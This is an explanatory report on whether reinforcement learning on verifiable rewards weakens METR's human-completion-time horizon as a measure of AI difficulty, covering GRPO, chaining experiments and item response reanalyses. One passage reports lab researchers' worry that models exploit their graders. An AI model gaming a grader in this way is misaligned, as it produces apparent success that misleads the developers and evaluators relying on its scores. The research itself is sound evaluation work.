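# Does reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards break human completion time as a measure of task difficulty for AI?

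## How human time came to measure task difficulty, and what it would mean for it to fail

The task-completion time horizon measures AI capability as a length of human work. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a nonprofit research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known pieces of evidence on how fast AI is improving. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law and that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development.

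The measure works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and nothing guarantees that they are. Since about 2024, developers have increasingly trained models on tasks that a program can grade. Whether a program can grade a task has no obvious connection to how long the task takes a person. This training could therefore make some long tasks easy for models while leaving some short ones hard, and a time horizon would then mean much less than it appears to.

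### One unit for very different models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Such scores carry little information when a model gets nearly everything right or nothing right. This happened with the tests used in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon. GPT-3 got 65% of the shortest items right and scored zero on a suite of longer software tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, got every short item right and 58% of the longer tasks. On each suite, one of the two models is at the end of the scale, so neither suite can show how far apart they are.

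In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), co-author David Rein said the aim was to have "a Y-axis", a single scale on which to plot models released many years apart. METR could have asked people to rate each task from 1 to 10, or used the share of people who fail it. Rein objected that both would mostly track expertise, which older benchmarks already covered. By then, models could solve olympiad problems but still fail at slightly awkward chores like booking a flight. Rein hoped that the time taken by people who already have the expertise would more closely track the number of actions a task requires.

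The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a competent person about as long as solving a simple differential equation, yet the equation seems harder. Rein answered that METR wanted to factor out expertise, though he also said it had not tried every alternative. So the case for human time was partly that anyone can understand it and partly that it fitted METR's data. The link between time and difficulty is therefore an observed regularity, which a change in how developers train models could disturb.

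The idea predates METR's measurements of it. Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra discussed related notions in 2020, and Richard Ngo proposed in 2023 to grade AI by the length of time over which it outperforms most human experts.

### From timed experts to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, all scored by a program. Sixty-six were single-step items that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. For example, fixing the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator with custom GPU code takes eight hours. The remaining seven were eight-hour research engineering problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench.

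METR then hired and timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, giving them the same resources as the AI models. The paper draws on more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours, and researchers estimated times for 21 tasks that lacked human times. The people were new to each task, so "human time" here means the time a skilled newcomer takes. On a few real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better.

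Where several people succeeded at a task, its human time is the geometric mean of their times, which amounts to averaging the logarithms. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. The geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure, and Kwa and colleagues report that it predicts model performance better than the ordinary mean. The calculation excludes failed attempts because people often gave up for reasons that have no bearing on a model, such as boredom, the wrong background, or a payment scheme that rewarded moving on. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failures into account raises horizons by 28–47%.

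Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, using a "scaffold", software that lets it run commands and see the results. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. On tasks that give partial scores, an attempt passes if its score meets a threshold that represents human performance.

The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. In the form that Nguyen and Fithian use, it is

logit p = a − b·log₂(t)

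where p is the model's probability of success and t is human time. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p); it equals zero at 50% and about 1.39 at 80%. The number a sets the height of the curve, and b, the slope, is how much the log-odds of success fall each time human time doubles. Logistic regression finds the a and b that make the observed results most likely. Tasks from a family of n similar tasks get a weight of 1/√n, so that many variants of one puzzle do not swamp everything else. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon lies where log₂(t) = a/b, which is to say at t = 2^(a/b).

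OpenAI's o1 has a 50% horizon of about 39 minutes. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the curve predicts 35% success on tasks of 78 minutes and 65% on tasks half as long as the horizon. The 2025 paper implies a slope of roughly 0.6, because models' 80% horizons there were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. At that slope, the log-odds difference of 1.39 between 50% and 80% success corresponds to 2.3 doublings of task length, or a factor of five.

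The procedure is related to item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, which estimates test-takers' ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty beforehand, as the logarithm of human time, and estimates only the model's ability. This allows the result to be given in hours and minutes. However, a task rated at eight hours keeps that rating even if every model solves it easily, because models' results do not affect the ratings.

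In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human completion time explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' average success across tasks. But the tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, and success dropped abruptly between tasks under a minute and the rest. A good fit over that whole range is weak evidence that four-hour tasks are harder for AI than one-hour tasks, which is the comparison that matters for recent models.

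### What a horizon is not

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them in parallel.

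The tasks used to measure the time horizon are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The measure therefore does not cover all jobs, most of which involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR (2026) also warned that a horizon of X hours does not mean people can delegate every task shorter than X, because some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or better.

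The estimates for the strongest models are also imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and notes that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. By May 2026, METR was calling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks with far longer estimated human times and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

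### Training on what a program can grade

In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model makes many attempts at a task and a program checks each one, for example by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running tests on code. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Because nobody has to grade the attempts by hand, developers can run the process on an enormous scale. But RLVR needs checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose outcome a program can grade quickly and reliably.

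RLVR became a main part of training during late 2024 and 2025. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model of this type, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in the R1 paper of January 2025. Kwa and colleagues listed reinforcement learning on outcomes as a possible reason why horizons had grown faster since 2024. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that "large scale-ups in RL" had brought somewhat faster progress but no very large jump.

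METR's tasks are checkable, so they are the kind of task that labs train on. METR concedes that to make gradable tasks that do not overestimate real-world performance at all, it would have to build more realistic training settings than the labs do. Even without cheating or leaked test tasks, a test will overestimate real-world performance if it favours the same kind of work as the training.

### Flattening

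Human time could stop measuring difficulty in three ways. The curve of AI success against human time could flatten, reverse over some range, or split into separate curves for different kinds of task. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Flattening means that the slope b approaches zero, so that a task's human time barely predicts whether the model will succeed. As the slope flattens, the same small improvement in the model lengthens its horizon by more. Suppose an improvement raises a by 0.3. On tasks at the model's old horizon, success goes from 50% to about 57%, and the horizon moves by 0.3/b doublings. With a slope of 0.6, that is half a doubling, and the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.4, while with a slope of 0.1 it is three doublings, and the horizon grows eightfold. The table shows this calculation for hypothetical models that all start with a 50% horizon of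 32 minutes.

| Slope b | Success on 1-minute tasks | Success on 17-hour tasks | 80% horizon | 50% horizon after a rises by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 95% | 5% | 6.5 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 0.4 | 88% | 12% | 2.9 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 0.1 | 62% | 38% | 0.1 seconds | 4 hours 16 minutes |

In the bottom row, a seven-point gain raises the model's 50% horizon from half an hour to more than four hours. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is so wide that the curve must be nearly flat, but a chart of 50% horizons alone would make the gain look much larger than it is.

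METR (2026) found a milder case in real data while analysing its own modelling choices. When it changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. The model's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, which implies a slope of about 0.4.

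Attributing that 0.4 to RLVR would be a mistake, because Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, where the data barely constrain the curve. In the same analysis, METR found that a single slope shared by all models predicted held-out results better than a separate slope for each, so the apparent differences between models may be largely noise. Errors in the human times can also flatten a curve on their own. A convincing case for flattening would need slopes for models from before and after RLVR became widespread, measured on the same tasks, with many tasks at every length and some correction for those errors.

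METR mentions one result that looks like complete flattening. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. METR has no explanation for the result. Price should be a fair proxy for engineers' hours, but it doesn't measure them directly.

### Reversal

In a reversal, a model does better on a band of longer tasks than on a band of shorter ones. For example, a model might succeed on 70% of ten-minute tasks, 40% of one-hour tasks, 60% of four-hour tasks and 30% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its success curve would cross 50% three times, so it would have no single 50% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's definition explicitly assumes that success falls strictly as human time rises.

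The usual logistic fit would hide a reversal, because the curve can only rise or only fall and gives a single horizon whatever bumps there are in the data. Finding a reversal requires looking at raw success rates by task length, or at curves that can rise as well as fall. METR tried two such curves on Opus 4.6, a rolling average and a locally fitted line. The locally fitted line was fragile, and sometimes never crossed 50% when METR added simulated noise to the human times.

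A few unusual tasks can also create the appearance of a reversal. Opus 4.6 did remarkably well on the eight-hour RE-Bench problems, with success rates between 86% and 100% on four that its predecessor had struggled with. Those problems involve finding the best possible value of some measurable quantity, and the model seems to be strong at optimisation generally. Excluding all publicly available tasks, including RE-Bench, cut its time horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic, which makes the model, told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspects that this shows how much a few tasks can change a result. Establishing a real reversal would require many unrelated tasks in both bands.

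### Split

When two kinds of task take humans the same time but have very different success rates, the overall curve still looks normal because it averages over both. The horizon then depends on the mix of tasks in the suite. If a model completes 90% of checkable two-hour tasks and 10% of other two-hour tasks, a suite with equal numbers of each gives 50% success at two hours, and so a horizon of two hours. If four fifths of the suite were checkable, the same model would succeed on 74% of two-hour tasks and have a longer horizon.

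Large gaps of this sort do exist. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software, and attributed this to weaknesses such as poor perception. Even within its main suite, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third, so something other than human time separates those two groups. Newsroom America reports that in the November 2026 update, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful. That result fits a split between checkable work and work that calls for judgment, but one failed assignment without a matched comparison cannot establish it.

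A proper test would compare tasks that take humans equally long, timed in the same way, but differ in whether a program can grade them. If RLVR caused a gap in AI success between the two kinds, the gap should also widen as this training grew. Kwa and colleagues came fairly close to this test. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a changing environment, and found that with each additional point, success fell about 8 percentage points further below what task length predicted. But the gap did not widen over time. On tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. This is some reassurance about messiness, but every task in both halves had an automatic scorer, so the comparison could not have detected a difference between tasks that a program can grade and tasks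 that it can't.

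## How RLVR decides which tasks a model gets better at: theory and training experiments

The RLVR update rule has no term for how long a task takes a person. What a model learns from a task depends on whether a program can grade the result and how often the model already succeeds. Length can still matter indirectly, because models usually fail more often at long tasks and need more computing power to practise them. In controlled experiments, models still succeed less often on longer problems after RLVR, but training on longer problems makes the decline less steep.

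### One update

Most academic experiments with RLVR use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close relative. The model first makes a group of attempts at the same task, often 8 or 16. It picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ. A program then grades each attempt, usually with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Next, the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group by computing an "advantage", which Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, define as

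Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the grade of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's grades. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. Tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens in attempts with a negative advantage become less so. A cap on how far one update can usefully move these probabilities keeps training stable.

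Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The mean grade is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. But if all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every grade equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task.

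*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, so each update came mostly from a separate term that holds the model close to its starting point.

### Pass rate and a grader

If a model's pass rate on a task is p, a group of G attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. With 16 attempts, that probability is 56% at a pass rate of 5% and only 1.6% at a pass rate of 0.1%. In the second case, the model makes about 1,000 attempts for every group it can learn from. Likewise, a model that passes 99.9% of the time fails at least once in only 1.6% of groups. Smaller groups are more likely to provide no signal. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026)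 puts the share of groups without any signal at 85% for a pass rate of 2% and groups of eight.

Because the formula does not include human completion time, a ten-minute task and a ten-hour task with the same pass rate are equally likely to produce a useful group.

Many tasks are outside the useful range at any given time. Bounhar and colleagues ran a 4-billion-parameter model 16 times on each of their training problems and found that pass rates were concentrated at 0 and 1. Developers therefore choose tasks partly by pass rate. Barber and Denain, in a post for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that sell them training tasks. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reached about 70%. Another recommended including some tasks at 0%, since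 these can become learnable once the model improves on easier ones.

The other requirement is a grader, and the interviewees' main worry was that models would find ways to exploit it. The grader also limits what a model can learn from tasks it passes. One researcher pointed out that many solutions to a coding task pass the tests, though some involve better engineering decisions. Training on the tests alone doesn't reward those better decisions. Labs also use language models to grade work against a written rubric, which extends training to some work that simple tests cannot cover.

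*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several ways to get around the zero-advantage problem, including replacing uniform groups with fresh ones and extracting a weaker signal from how uncertain the model was about each token. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model just enough of the opening of a known solution to bring its pass rate into the useful range. These methods widen the set of tasks a model can learn from, but most still work by adjusting the pass rate.

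### Why length could matter anyway

Human completion time may still track task difficulty for AI after RLVR, because longer tasks tend to have lower pass rates and take more compute per attempt. If so, RLVR would in practice improve models more on short tasks, even though the training rule ignores length.

Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. In the first stage of training, when a model learns by predicting the next token of existing text, it can gain about three bits from every token. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 produced around a million tokens per attempt on METR's longer tasks, so training on such tasks would yield less than one bit per million tokens. An attempt of 10,000 tokens can yield as much information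 with a hundredth of the computing power, so a lab with a fixed amount of computing power gets far more practice out of short tasks.

Ord concedes that this is only a ceiling on what a model could learn, that scoring partial success would raise it, and that some bits are much more useful than others. In a later commentary on Ord's analysis, Epoch AI adds that there is little data on how RL scales and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Ord guesses that, because RL is inefficient, models will become very good at the tasks labs choose for training and improve less at others. That would tend to make models better at checkable tasks than at other tasks of the same length.

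Low pass rates on long tasks could be a much bigger obstacle, because pass rates can fall exponentially with the number of parts in a task. If a model gets each part right with probability 90%, it completes 35% of 10-part tasks but only 0.5% of 50-part tasks. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the ratio of signal to noise in each update shrinks as p^(n/2), where p is the chance of solving each part and n is the number of parts. The number of attempts needed to learn then grows exponentially with n. In one of the paper's simulations, getting a single success took more than 12 million attempts.

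To remedy this, they break a reference solution into intermediate results and reward the model for each one it reaches. This largely removes the exponential penalty, and models improved on mathematics problems where training on final answers alone had made no progress. But the penalty remains for long tasks that lack either a reference solution or a program that can recognise each intermediate result.

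Long attempts also make it hard to tell which actions deserved the reward. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it penalizes good early decisions when a later mistake makes the attempt fail. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) measured this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Between 39% and 47% of attempts during training were partial successes, which received the same zero reward as complete failures. After training with GRPO, the model completed 76.7% of tasks that need at most four actions but only 53.5% of those that need more than seven.

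How quickly this gets worse with length is unsettled. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that the noise in the training signal can grow exponentially with the number of actions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the problem, also concludes that long attempts are harder to learn from. But it finds no general multiplier for length alone, because the noise also depends on the model and the method.

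Developers can reduce these problems by lengthening tasks gradually. *Long-MDR* (2026), a method for training research agents, starts with a small allowance of tool calls and expands it to 75 turns, because extra turns early in training mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong. Starting with a long allowance sometimes helps, though. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) found that it helped on tasks spanning several apps but destabilised training on another benchmark. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), it slowed learning at first but gave better results on complex websites. *KLong* (2026), which trains agents to reproduce research papers, notes that the longest tasks no longer fit in the amount of text a model can take in at once.

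All of these factors depend on how many tokens and actions the model needs. They tie difficulty to human time only where tasks that take people longer also take the model more tokens and actions. But a model can write a short script to search a large space of settings that might take a person a day to search by hand.

### Training on deeper proofs

To measure how the training required grows with task length, researchers need tasks that differ in length and little else. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScaleLogic, a logic puzzle generator built for this purpose. Each puzzle lists facts, rules such as "if Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal", and four candidate conclusions, only one of which follows. The depth D is the number of layers of inference in the proof of that conclusion. The generator can also make the logic richer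 by adding "and", "not", "or" and finally "for all" to plain if-then rules.

For each type of logic and each maximum depth D, the researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on puzzles of every depth up to D. They counted the training steps T it needed to reach 90% accuracy on new puzzles. The results fit a power law, T ∝ D^γ, with an exponent γ of 1.05 for if-then rules and 2.60 for the richest logic. Doubling the depth therefore roughly doubled the number of steps for if-then rules and multiplied it by about six for the richest logic. A power law fit better than an exponential for every type of logic.

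This is much more encouraging for training on long tasks than the exponential growth that Fu and colleagues describe. One likely reason for the difference is the multiple-choice format. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so nearly every group of 16 attempts would include a success at any depth. Few real eight-hour tasks offer a 25% chance of success by guessing. Counting training steps also understates the growth in compute if deeper puzzles require longer attempts.

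The exponent also depended on the training schedule. With "and" included in the logic, it was 1.33 when puzzle depth increased gradually during training, 1.70 when all depths were mixed, and 2.36 when the model trained only on the deepest puzzles.

Success still fell with depth after training. Wang and colleagues tested their models on puzzles deeper than any used in training, and accuracy fell to the level of random guessing at about three times the training depth. Training on deeper puzzles extended the range of depths the models could solve, roughly in proportion to the training depth.

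### Chaining short problems together

Another way to lengthen a task is to join several problems so that each depends on the answer to the one before. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) did this with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In one chain, the model computes a babysitter's pay, uses it to set the price of a wallet, and uses the money still needed for the wallet as the number of pages in a letter. The program checks only the final answer. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five.

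*R-HORIZON* (2025) describes a similar experiment with harder mathematics and a stronger model. The experiment started from R1-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length, and trained copies of it on single problems, chains of two problems or chains of four. Each copy then attempted problems from the MATH500 benchmark, alone and in chains of eight, where it had to get all eight right.

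The table gives the results and two figures calculated from them. The slope is how much the log-odds of success fall with each doubling of chain length, measured between the two lengths shown. The last column gives the estimated chain length at which success crosses 50%, found by drawing a straight line in log-odds between the nearest reported lengths.

| Experiment and training | Success on one problem | Success on long chain | Slope | Chain length at 50% |
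|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1, before training | 82.8% | 3.6% (five problems) | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| h1, single problems only | 86.8% | 3.9% | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| h1, chains up to five | 86.0% | 9.8% | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| R-Horizon, before training | 93.6% | 11.8% (eight problems) | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| R-Horizon, single problems only | 95.6% | 8.4% | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| R-Horizon, chains of two | 95.4% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| R-Horizon, chains of four | 94.6% | 50.6% | 0.9 | 8.1 |

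In both experiments, RLVR on single problems raised success on single problems but barely changed success on long chains, so the curve became slightly steeper. RLVR on chains flattened the curve. In R-Horizon, the chain length at 50% success rose from about three problems to eight and the slope fell by roughly 40%, while success on single problems hardly changed. This is evidence that RLVR can flatten a success curve, though the flattest slope in the table is still steeper than the 0.6 implied by METR's 2025 data.

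So the effect of RLVR on the curve depends on how long the training tasks are. If labs train mostly on short tasks, human time could become a better predictor of success. Barber and Denain's interviewees reported growing demand for longer tasks, which could have the opposite effect.

Training on long chains took some care. In h1, training only on chains of five left success on chains of five at 1.5%, below where it started. Mixing all the lengths from the beginning did worse still, cutting success on chains of two from 35% to 13%. In R-Horizon, pass rates again determined what went into training, which included only chains that the model was expected to solve more than a quarter of the time, based on its pass rates on the separate problems.

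Motwani and colleagues offer a simple theory of why gradually lengthening the chains helps. The number of attempts a model needs per update grows exponentially with chain length H if it trains directly on chains of that length, but only in proportion to H if it masters each length before moving to the next. The proof assumes that each new step requires a skill separate from the earlier ones and that the model does not forget what it has learned. Neither assumption holds exactly in real training, but the chains-of-five run failed, as the theory predicts.

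In other experiments, models handled somewhat longer combinations than they had practised. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of problems raised accuracy on triples from 40% to 69% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% in a 30-billion-parameter one. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models trained on combinations of exactly three operations did better on combinations of up to eight than models that had only imitated worked examples.

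The way a task combines skills seems to matter as much as the length of the combination. *OMEGA* (2025) found that training on two mathematical skills separately did not reliably help when a problem needed both. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), however, success at writing programs that simulate bouncing objects rose from near zero to 60–70% on unseen combinations of features. The paper attributes the difference to the mathematics problems requiring a new strategy, whereas code modules can simply be merged. Success stayed near zero on simulations with a qualitatively new kind of motion.

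*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) shows that the structure of a problem affects how readily models learn it, even when length is held fixed. Models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They learned expressions that divide the work evenly between two halves before they learned lopsided ones, and among expressions of equal depth they remained weak on those with most of the work on the right-hand side. A person might take about the same time on all of these expressions.

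### Length relative to the token budget

The number of tokens a developer lets the model use per attempt also affects which tasks it can learn. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) defines the relative budget as ξ = H/E[T], where H is the token limit and E[T] is the average number of tokens the model needs to reach its first correct solution. If a problem takes 20,000 tokens on average, a limit of 10,000 gives ξ = 0.5 and a limit of 40,000 gives ξ = 2.

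The theory predicts that when ξ is far below 1, almost every attempt runs out of tokens and the model needs an extremely large number of attempts to learn. Learning is most efficient when ξ is near 1. When ξ is far above 1, the model already solves the problem comfortably, so each update improves it little. In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B were trained on mathematics under different token limits. Accuracy after training was negligible at small ξ, rose sharply near 1 and levelled off after about 1.5.

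These experiments changed the token limit and kept the problems the same, so they do not show how success varies with task length after training. They show that the longest learnable task depends partly on how many tokens a developer is willing to pay for. Bounhar and colleagues also saw this when they raised the limit from 16,000 to 42,000 tokens for 256 problems that their model had never solved, and it solved a significant fraction of them. A model also needs fewer tokens as it improves, which raises ξ for problems that were previously out of reach.

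The theory assumes that earlier solutions earn a larger reward, but most RLVR gives the same reward for any correct answer, and extending the theory to that case is still an open problem. The theory also leaves out problems that the model has no realistic chance of solving, which matter most for whether RLVR can reach much longer tasks.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

If RLVR requires a model to succeed at a task at least occasionally, perhaps it can only make the model more reliable at what it could already do. The model would then still fail at tasks far beyond its original ability, and improvement on shorter tasks would make the success curve steeper.

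To test whether RLVR lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models' pass@k before and after RLVR and concluded that the reasoning in the trained models was already present in the originals. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tracked individual questions, giving each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question in their main comparisons. After RLVR, one 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 questions that the original had not, but failed 175 that the original had solved. Both versions solved another 2,388. On a graph-colouring puzzle, RLVR raised success on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but both versions solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts.

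The most relevant reply for long tasks comes from h1. On chains of six, seven and eight problems, longer than any in training, the trained model did much better than the original, even when both models had 128 attempts at each chain. However, if a model's pass rate is well below 1%, all 128 attempts will usually fail, so the original model may have had some ability that samples as large as Wu and colleagues' would have revealed.

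Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied agents that use tools over several rounds. The trained agent's lead over the original grew as both received more attempts, whereas in mathematics it usually shrinks. They argue that repeated sampling cannot substitute for a strategy that responds to earlier results. Most tasks on METR's longer suites involve this kind of interaction, so their finding probably applies to those tasks better than results from single-answer mathematics do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports gains at 256 attempts, but it used guidance from a teacher model on the hardest problems, so RLVR was not the only source of new ability.

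This dispute matters less for measuring a time horizon than for predicting how far RLVR alone can extend the curve. METR measures how often an ordinary attempt succeeds, so a task that goes from 12% to 96% crosses the 50% line whether or not the ability is "new". A user with a day-long task also wouldn't normally want to run it 2,048 times and search for the one good result. But if Wu and colleagues are right, progress on much longer tasks requires better original models, partial credit or worked examples as well as RLVR.

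### Steps are not hours

Most of these experiments use models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. R-Horizon found that larger models lost less accuracy on long chains, so accuracy may fall less steeply with length in the leading systems than in these experiments.

The measure of length is a bigger problem. Eight chained problems should take a person roughly eight times as long as one, so chain length approximates human time within a single kind of problem. But METR's tasks also differ in kind. An hour-long task might involve finding a subtle bug or writing routine code. The chain experiments hold the kind of problem fixed, which is probably a large part of why their slopes are so steep. Human time could therefore still be only weakly related to success across real tasks.

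These experiments also could hardly have produced a reversal, because a model that can do the long version of a task can nearly always do the short one. A chain of eight contains a chain of four, and a deep proof contains shallower ones. Real tasks are not nested this way, so success on a long one does not imply success on a shorter one.

These experiments trained and tested models only on checkable problems, so they provide no evidence on whether RLVR widens the gap between checkable work and other work that takes humans the same time. A training experiment could test this by measuring a model on both kinds of work before and after RLVR, with human judges scoring the work that programs can't check.

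## Item response analyses of METR's tasks: does human time track difficulty for AI?

METR's results cover stronger AI models and more realistic tasks than the training experiments do. Statisticians can estimate how hard each task is for AI from the pattern of successes and failures, then compare those estimates with human time. Analyses published in 2026 found that difficulty for AI rises strongly with human time over the full range of METR's tasks. However, tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and human time barely predicts difficulty among tasks that take about 2 to 30 minutes. None of these analyses measured the effect of RLVR directly.

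### Estimating difficulty from successes and failures

To apply item response theory (IRT) to AI, statisticians treat the AI models as the test-takers and the tasks as the questions. The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, is

logit p = aⱼ − dᵢ

where p is the probability that AI j succeeds at task i, aⱼ is the AI's ability and dᵢ is the task's difficulty. An AI with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance on a task of difficulty −1, a 50% chance on a task of difficulty 1 and a 12% chance on a task of difficulty 3. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most likely. Only the gap between ability and difficulty affects the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero and its numbers have no everyday meaning.

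The two-parameter model gives each task a second number, its discrimination kᵢ:

logit p = kᵢ(aⱼ − dᵢ)

A task's discrimination, k, is how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If an AI's ability exceeds a task's difficulty by 1, its chance of success is 88% when k is 2 but only 62% when k is 0.5.

Replacing dᵢ with b·log₂(t) in the Rasch model gives every AI's success curve the same slope. For its headline figures, METR instead fits a separate slope for each AI. This is unusual because slopes in IRT normally vary by task. Kwa and colleagues preferred to vary them by AI partly because they had far fewer AIs than tasks, and so fewer slopes to estimate.

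Slopes that vary by AI also help detect flattening. A standard IRT fit gives each task one difficulty for all AIs, so if RLVR made long tasks easier for only some AIs, averaging across them would hide the change. In METR's 2025 data, a single difficulty scale was a reasonable approximation, since the correlation between two AIs' results across tasks averaged about 0.73.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

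Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, ending with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May 2026. Their starting point was the shared-slope curve, which Alexander Barry had tried in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). That curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. Their Model 1 drops this assumption:

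logit p = aⱼ − b·f(log₂ t)

Here f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which never slopes downward. All 26 AIs share the same curve. METR had already tried monotone splines without much success, probably because it fitted a separate one to each AI.

Model 2 is an "explanatory" IRT model, meaning that known features of a task explain part of its difficulty. Each task's difficulty is f(log₂ t) plus two random amounts, one shared by all tasks in the same family and one specific to the task. The typical size of these amounts can change with task length. Model 2 also allows repeated runs of one AI on one task to agree more often than independent attempts would. To get an AI's success curve, Nguyen and Fithian average over the difficulties that tasks of a given length might have.

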